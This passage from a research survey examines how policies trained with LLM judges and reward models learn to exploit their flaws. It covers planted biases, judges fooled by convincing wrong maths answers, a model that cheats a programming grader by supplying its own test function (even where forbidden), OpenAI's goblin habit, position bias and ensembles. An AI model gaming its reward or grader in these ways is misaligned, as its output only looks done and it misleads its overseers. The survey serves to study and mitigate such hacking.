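| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
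| HealthBench | A fixed layout | – | Never |

Within each set of tasks, the policy was quicker to learn the features that correlated with good answers, probably because training on good answers makes these features more common even before the bonus has much effect. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited features were too rare in their settings for the policy to find in the time available.

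How fast a feature spread after that depended on how hard it was to write. When told directly to use the fixed layout, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout was the only feature that spread slowly once exploitation had begun.

Self-praise was the last bias to take hold and did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias, 43.2 with the early bonus for blessing phrases, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. This complicates the finding that rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage fade. Egashira and colleagues ran those tests for at most 300 steps, and self-praise had not taken hold here by step 300 either. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step for step, but some biases may appear only in longer runs.

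### Which natural flaws a policy finds

Natural errors may lack the trigger that planted errors have by design. The leaky programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* accept the same wrong programs every time. Over 400 steps of training, these errors inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out problems the policy finished only 0.20 points behind one trained with far more thorough tests. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong outputs, and the wrong programs the tests accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes of many kinds, with no obvious common feature that the policy could reuse across problems. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger or longer-trained policies might still find a pattern.

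Model judges can have much broader flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that some accept outputs with no content, and that several policies trained on these judges' verdicts have collapsed.

A judge may have many such flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. For 14 known kinds of worthless answer, they measured how often the policy produced each kind before training and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the exposure. Multiplying it by the number of outputs in a training step gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs. If 4% of the 256 outputs in a step are one kind of worthless answer and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy receives about six undeserved rewards.

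The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Exposure measures something different from the product Gupta and Joshi propose. Egashira and colleagues' triggers always worked but differed in how good the surrounding outputs were, whereas Lyu and colleagues' answers were all worthless but differed in how often the judge accepted them.

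The policy would have been unlikely to find these flaws on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model fell into any of the 14 kinds. Lyu and colleagues had to add examples to an earlier round of training, and in three control runs without those examples, the policy exploited no flaws in 300 steps. Their method therefore predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first better than it predicts how often the policy would exploit flaws without the added examples.

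All of the exploitation happened on hard questions. At first, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard questions and about two-thirds on easy ones, so a wrongly accepted output had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard ones. Fixing one flaw gave little protection. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the answer that the policy had exploited in an earlier run, they delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy exploited another answer.

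### Do stronger judges hold out longer?

Lyu and colleagues' judges could compare an output with the right answer. A judge without an answer key has to rely more on whether a solution looks right, which gives the policy a much broader feature to exploit. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, using verdicts from the same model, which had no answer key. The policy had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge passed 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

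The wrong answers had become more convincing to other judges too. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before the last round of training and 77% after. Judges built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma also accepted more of them. The accepted errors were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before, so padding does not explain the increase.

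The policy exploits the judge by making wrong answers convincing, so it can do less damage when it is already accurate. When Zhou allowed full reasoning, accuracy started at about 84%, and the judge's pass rate ended only 9 points above the policy's true accuracy. Even low accuracy did not always lead to exploitation. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, pass rates rose clearly in only three of five runs.

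Choosing the judge's favourite output can have the same effect, even without training. On programming problems, Zhou found that picking the judge's favourite from 16 candidates widened the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth from 20 to 59 points, while the share of working programs rose only from 27% to 29%. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a search over a judge's instructions that ended by deleting its rubric. The software then recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 every time, which happened to be closer to the human reviewers' average than the judge's real scores.

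How fast a judge fails may depend on the gap in ability between it and the policy, or on the judge's own ability, whatever the policy. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested both explanations by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges of 0.6 to 8 billion, in 12 pairings. None of the judges had an answer key. No pairing raised the policy's accuracy on new questions by more than 4 points, while rewarding the 1.5-billion policy for correct answers raised it by 5.4. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were again fluent. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

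Wang took the wrong answers each judge would have rejected at first and measured what share of them it later accepted. The share ranged from 37% to 99%. It tended to be lower for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Two comparisons Wang planned in advance also count against the gap explanation. In one, the smaller policy fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge, although the smaller judge had the bigger lead over its policy. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

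The experiment also provides little evidence about policies stronger than their judges, since only one judge was smaller than its policy and the two solved about equally many problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) covers that case, and Wang cites its finding that weakening the judge further speeds up exploitation. Either explanation predicts this, because weakening the judge also widens the gap between it and the policy.

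Developers cannot infer a judge's resistance to exploitation from its size or test score. With the smaller policy, the share of newly accepted errors among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four much larger judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones were more resistant once training began.

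Changing the order of the judge's steps made a larger difference in Zhou's experiments. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Zhou also trained policies on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

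The answer-first rule works only if the judge can solve the problem. When Zhou applied it to programming problems, the gap between verdict and truth fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

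## How a small reward preference for goblins spread through OpenAI's models

In the experiments above, researchers either planted a judge's bias or knew where to look for one, but OpenAI had to work backwards from the effect. From late 2025, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality and explains how it spread to users and models unconnected to that personality. The habit was annoying at worst, but a more serious bias could spread in the same way.

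### Finding the reward

OpenAI first measured the goblin references in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

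The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff looked into which conversations it came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions before the start of the conversation. The "Nerdy" instructions told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This difference alone doesn't show that training played a role, because a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. OpenAI accepts that the instructions explain part of the pattern.

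OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but OpenAI gives no figure for the preference's size. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the style around them. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful than one that doesn't, so a reward for playfulness that worked as intended would favour it too.

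It is therefore hard to call any single score a mistake. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was repetition across answers, which a judge cannot detect when it scores outputs one at a time.

Outsiders had a harder time investigating the habit because they could not see the rewards. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, Arena, a site where people compare AI models, posted a chart of creature words across GPT models that confirmed the habit. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of short tests that failed to reproduce it. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in five of the ten creature trials. The post presented these results as evidence against a training artefact.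 The habit probably didn't show up because the prompts were about creatures and fantasy, whereas the habit was to mention goblins in metaphors about other subjects.

### Beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions. It found that creature words became more common during training both with and without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy outputs mentioning goblins had risen from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, the share of other outputs might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy outputs to the others. But the two rates would also rise together if something else in training favoured creature words under all instructions. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI does not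 report having done so.

The pattern is less even in the released models. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's figures show that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The comparison reflects everything that changed between the two models, so it doesn't contradict the training data, but it suggests that the habit spread most easily to personalities with a tone similar to Nerdy's.

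Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer on two small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained the models to imitate answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same instruction before each answer. One instruction they tried was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In one set of runs, a model trained under a persona mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers under that persona and 0.4% of its answers under other instructions. When the model had first learned the habit without an instruction, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%.

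Much of that 68.0% comes from the first round of training, which alone had produced a rate of 46.4% under other instructions. The persona training added about 22 points, but it added almost nothing in a model that had not been through the first round. A habit rewarded under one persona may therefore spread more easily when the model already has it elsewhere.

OpenAI's models may have been in that position. Ace Linguist (2026) uses old chats to date the goblins to GPT-4o, well before GPT-5.1, and suspects they come from the humour of Tumblr, a blogging site where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier. This origin fits OpenAI's account, since a reward can only reinforce what a policy already writes.

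Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which the model learned from rewards instead of imitating examples. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, under an instruction to act as an expert programmer. A flaw in the grader let the model pass by supplying its own test function. After training, the model cheated this way on 49.8% of problems under the programmer instruction, and on 53.6% under an instruction that explicitly forbade it. Behaviour learned from a reward can therefore carry over to a setting where the developer has forbidden it.

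### From one model to the next

Transfer explains how goblins could appear for other users of the same model. GPT-5.5 probably also acquired them partly from its training data. Besides rewarding a model's own outputs, developers train it to imitate example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They often take these examples from text that models have already written. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style makes a tic more common in a model's outputs, some of those outputs become fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more readily.

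When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the fine-tuning examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from them.

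OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped once Nerdy was gone, but this is a weak test of the explanation because Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of all goblin mentions in ChatGPT. Most of those would have disappeared with it whatever their cause.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the correction came too late for that model. Employees trying it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. It leaves the trained habit in place, and OpenAI published a command to remove the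 instruction for users who wanted the goblins back.

A developer could also try to contain such a habit during training. In their programming experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing what the model writes when it has no instructions. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four instructions they tested. Accuracy under the programmer instruction was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training instruction, also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. Nobody has reported trying the new penalty on a reward for style, where the aim would be to keep the playfulness only under the Nerdy personality.

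### How a small bonus compounds

OpenAI has not published the size of the goblin bonus or the details of its training method, so this calculation is only an illustration. It uses the same formula as the example of the stressed raters. If outputs with a goblin earn a bonus d and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, training under a KL penalty with weight b multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(d/b). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades reward against the penalty, and the formula follows from that policy.

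Now suppose each generation starts from the previous one, and the penalty applies only to changes from that new starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that n such rounds lead to the same best policy as a single round with the penalty weight cut to b/n. If p is the share of outputs with a goblin, then

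$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{nd/b}.$$

When d equals b, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 after one generation and about 20 after three. If training instead measured each generation's change from the original model, the factor would stay at about 2.7 for any number of generations.

A new model may inherit only part of the old one's habit, for example because older outputs make up only some of its training data. The last column of the table assumes that half of the increase in the log odds carries over to each new model. Both columns assume that d equals b and that one output in 1,000 initially has a goblin.

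| Generations | Share with a goblin, all carried over | Share with a goblin, half carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.69% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.72% |

If each generation of models fully inherits the habit from the last, it is easy to miss for several generations and then appears in half of all outputs. If each generation inherits only half of it, the habit levels off at about seven times its starting rate. Filtering the training data therefore helps even if it misses many examples, provided the reward doesn't grow stronger in the meantime.

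The size of the bonus matters only relative to the penalty, so a very small preference is enough when the penalty is weak. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 is a factor of 2.75, close to what one round with d equal to b would produce. The match is a coincidence, since other things also changed between the models, but it shows that an increase this large doesn't require a large bonus.

With fresh, zero-mean noise in place of the bonus, d is zero and the expected factor stays at 1 after any number of generations.

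The effect of changing the judge between generations would fall in between. Suppose each new judge has a fixed preference of size b, equally likely to be for or against goblins. The shifts then partly cancel, and after nine generations the odds have typically changed by a factor of about 20, up or down. Nine generations with the same goblin-favouring judge would multiply the odds by about 8,100.

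## Asking the same judge twice

A developer with only one judge can still check it for errors by repeating a question, rewording it or, if the judge compares two answers, swapping their order. None of this should affect the verdict, so if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong at least once. Averaging the verdicts cancels errors that depend on what the developer varied, but not errors that are the same in every version.

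### Repeating the question

If each score is the true quality plus a fixed error and fresh noise of spread e, averaging n scores reduces the spread of the noise to e/√n but leaves the fixed error unchanged.

A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even when developers try to remove the randomness. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero a judge should always give the same verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four cloud-hosted judges ten times at temperature zero. The judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed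 about 40% of the time, which is roughly the rate expected if seven or eight runs in ten favour one verdict. The changes mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark, and Gemini put the same models in the top five every time.

The ten runs could not show whether the judge preferred the first answer, because the reference answer always came first. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested the effects of repetition and answer order separately, using four small open models as judges. When they repeated 100 comparisons with the answers in the same order, no verdict changed. When they reversed the answers, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

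Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same combination of high repeatability and position bias in larger tests. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. But when the judges saw the answers in both orders, the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from the neutral 50% by 19.2 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

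### Rewording the question

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change which answer it prefers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only the order of the scoring options in a rubric. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, then chose a different best answer in 21% to 38% of cases. Averaging over several orders would reduce this effect.

Some rewordings also change what the judge knows. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of nearly identical experiment designs, one from a published machine learning paper and the other with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on hard pairs when asked which design contained the planted flaw than when asked which was sounder. The first of these questions revealed that there was a flaw, so the change in their verdicts doesn't show that they were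 inconsistent.

### Swapping two answers

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues set out a rule for order effects in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. A verdict that flips with the order counts as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this rule.

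Suppose a judge scores two answers side by side. X deserves 3 points and Y deserves 4, but the judge adds 2 points to whichever comes first. In the lower half of the table, the judge also adds 4 points to X for being longer.

| Bonus | Order | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | X first | 5 | 4 | X |
| First place | Y first | 3 | 6 | Y |
| First place | Average | 4 | 5 | Y |
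| First place and length | X first | 9 | 4 | X |
| First place and length | Y first | 7 | 6 | X |
| First place and length | Average | 8 | 5 | X |

With only the first-place bonus, the verdict flips when the order is swapped. Averaging each answer's two scores gives both answers half the bonus, so Y leads by exactly 1 point, as it should. The length bonus goes to X in both orders, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The judge then prefers the worse answer both times and passes the consistency check.

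The first-place bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same size for both answers. If the judge adds b₁ to X's score when X is first and b₂ to Y's score when Y is first, averaging over the two orders still biases the comparison towards X by (b₁ − b₂)/2.

Zheng and colleagues' rule needs only verdicts, not scores, but it discards information. It records a tie in the upper half of the table, where averaging finds the better answer. With this judge, it will record a tie for any pair of answers whose quality differs by less than the first-place bonus.

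Judging each pair only once, in a random order, takes less compute and turns a fixed bias into random noise. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this when collecting rewards for a policy. The bias can be very large. Changing the order moved the score of one existing reward model, RRM-7B, between 75.8 and 29.6 on an instruction-following test.

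Shaik and colleagues suggest another way to save calls. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict, whether swapping would change that verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict did not, the classifier rated the first as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could then swap only the risky pairs, though Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls this would save.

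### How often current judges flip

Reversing the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict much more often when the answers are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as all the outputs in a GRPO group come from one policy. The table shows how often reversing a pair changed the verdict, including changes between a win and a tie.

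| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human judges | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Some of these changes are noise rather than an effect of position, because the models ran at their default temperature. The human figures include ordinary disagreement, because different people judged the two orders. Feng and colleagues also had a judge write down its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, which cut its inconsistency by 16.1%.

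Newer judges still change their choice on hard pairs when the order is swapped. Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. On the remaining 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order 47% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

The size and direction of the bias can change with the task. Norman and colleagues found little position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and counted 908 comparisons in which order affected the result. The model chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

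The measured flip rate also depends on how software reads the judge's verdict. Some software takes the verdict from the judge's first word instead of letting it write a full response. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not normally have opened with its verdict. Reading the first word gave a flip rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% for the full response.

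### Consistent and wrong

When a verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy over the two orders is 50%. The judge can still have useful information. In 85.5% of the cases where Ebadian and colleagues' judges were right in only one order, their reasoning in that order had identified the planted flaw. Without a trusted label, though, a developer cannot tell which verdict to keep.

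A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues' judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the flawed design in both orders on about 10% of Ebadian and colleagues' pairs. Some of those pairs may be faulty questions, since human reviewers confirmed only an estimated 86% of the benchmark.

The more repeatable judge can be the worse one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But Qwen's scores agreed better with human ratings overall. On mathematics, Qwen's correlation with human ratings was 0.506 and Llama's was 0.026.

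Feng and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about consistency. Across their 13 judges, those that flipped less also made fewer errors on labelled questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Stronger models are usually better at both, so consistency is a reasonable first filter when choosing among ordinary models. It would be a poor target for training a judge, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would never flip and would rank answers without contradiction.

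A judge can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on edits that changed only an answer's surface and edits that changed its claims. Judges scored 0.945 for ignoring the surface edits but only 0.319 for responding to the changes in content. They tended to detect when a claim was broadened to cover more cases, but mostly missed when it was stated more firmly.

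Scoring each answer separately removes order effects, but the judge can no longer compare the answers. Accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points for every judge that Ebadian and colleagues tested this way.

### Position, length and the policy

A policy cannot control whether a judge reads its output first or second, so it cannot learn to exploit a judge that favors the first output. If the training software compares outputs within a group in random order, this bias helps good and bad outputs alike and averages out over many groups. But a policy can write longer outputs, and would benefit every time if the judge favors length. Swapping the order therefore removes a bias that training would have trouble exploiting, but not the length bias, which it could exploit easily.

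Position bias can still weaken training when the judge compares each output with a fixed reference answer that always comes second. Every output then gets the same bonus for being shown first. GRPO subtracts out this bonus when scores are numerical, but if the judge gives only a win or a loss, a large bonus can make every output win, leaving no difference in scores to learn from.

Length bias seems to have shrunk. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 on MT-Bench. This is reassuring about typical answers, but a policy in training may write much longer ones.

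Controlling answer length to test for length bias can also backfire. Chen and colleagues point out that in RewardBench, a common test for judges, the better answer is never longer than the worse one, so a judge that simply prefers shorter answers looks accurate.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds an irrelevant feature to the worse answer and counts a judge as biased only if it preferred the better answer before the change. This distinguishes bias from a failure to recognize the better answer, which a consistency check without labels cannot do.

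### Which judges train better policies

More repeatable or more accurate judgments do not always produce better policies. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how they asked a judge for its verdicts while training two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. They used GRPO with eight outputs per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, checked each output against a list of criteria, and a stronger model graded the finished policies.

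The judges' verdicts were most repeatable when they gave no explanation, but this format produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons. Having the judges give a verdict first and then explain it produced the best policy in 12.

Accuracy didn't predict policy quality either. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, it agreed less with a panel of stronger models in all four settings. Yet policies trained on its ratings scored higher than those trained on its true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points out of 100. The accuracy comparison is rough, because only the ratings get partial credit for being close.

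Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to fewer ties. Suppose six of eight outputs score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six each get an advantage of +0.47, and the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. Training pushes the policy strongly away from the worst output but doesn't favor any of the six over the others.

The harm from ties across a whole group varied. When Qwen2.5-3B checked all the criteria in one call instead of separately, the share of science questions with eight equal rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for one policy, and that policy's score on held-out science questions fell from 51.6 to 49.4. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only a verdict instead of explaining first, the share for medical questions rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the same policy's score hardly changed, at 32.3 compared with 32.1. Checking the criteria together also made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, so the ties may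 not explain the whole drop in the science score.

Breaking ties helps only if the new differences reflect quality. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so eight equally good outputs whose scores differ by tiny random amounts get advantages as large as those in a group with real differences. A tie would be better there, because each output would get an advantage of zero.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses Zheng and colleagues' rule for training. Used this way, the rule creates more ties as a policy's outputs become more alike, because more of the differences between them are smaller than the judge's position bonus. Averaging numerical scores from both orders would also take two calls per pair, but it would preserve those small differences.

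## Ensembles of reward models and panels of judges

If a judge makes the same error every time, repeating the question or swapping the order of the answers cannot remove it, but a different judge may not make it. Developers therefore average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, or ask a panel of language models to vote. This helps less when the members make the same mistakes, as current models often do.

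### What averaging can remove

Suppose M judges score the same output. Each judge's error has mean b and variance v, and the errors of any two judges have covariance c, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. The expected squared error of the average score is then

$$b^2+\frac{v}{M}+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)c.$$

Averaging does not change the bias b. The weights on v and c come from counting the M² products in the square of an average of M errors. Of these, M multiply a judge's error by itself and M(M − 1) multiply the errors of two different judges.

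If b is 0.3, v is 1 and c is 0.4, the expected squared error is 1.09 for one judge, 0.61 for five and 0.50 for a hundred. Adding more judges can't bring it below b² + c, which is 0.49. If the judges have different biases, b is their average, so opposite biases can still offset each other.

Whether a shared flaw counts as bias (b) or covariance (c) depends on what varies. When reward models from many training runs that differ only in their random seeds score one long answer, c is zero because the seeds are independent, and a preference for length that every run produces is part of b. If the judges are fixed and the answers vary instead, the same preference raises all the judges' scores on long answers together, so it is part of c. In that case b is only a general leniency, which GRPO subtracts anyway. In both cases, adding members does not remove the shared preference for length.

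### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that judges choose between two verdicts, that each is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their errors are independent given the correct verdict. A majority is then right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote, and nine reach 90%.

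The same arithmetic applies to a training reward. If three judges each accept 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 90% and 22%, which raises J from 0.5 to 0.68. If they always make the same errors, J stays at 0.5.

When judges are usually wrong, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority verdict less accurate. If nine independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time. A bigger panel can therefore do worse on some outputs even if its judges are accurate on average, because most of them may overrate a feature those outputs share.

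### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers turned to reward-model ensembles after Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a single reward model goes wrong. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that every output had a known "true" score, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against one of the small models, the true score rose and then fell. When the policy simply returned the best of n outputs, the change in true score followed

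$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the distance that a KL penalty measures, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that value, the whole gain has gone.

Independent noise does not easily explain the fall in quality. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the winner's curse reduces the gain from choosing high scores, but choosing more strictly never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or the errors were not independent noise.

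Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up with five reward models that shared training data and a pretrained model but had different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented outputs, each scored by three reward models.

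| Output | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| B | 1 | 1, 1, 10 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

The mean ranks B above A because one reward model badly overrates B, while the other two rules rank A above B. But all three rules rank C highest because every reward model overrates it.

Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, then used an ensemble of reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 outputs. Choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the true score, but choosing by its lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented this. In PPO training, these two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score.

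Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. All 25 did about equally well on test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

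Ensembles worked best when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Some exploitation persisted even with the mixed ensembles. A policy trained to be helpful learned to format roughly half its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and omitted numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. In each case the members all scored the change as an improvement, just as they agree on output C in the table, so a penalty on disagreement could not discourage it.

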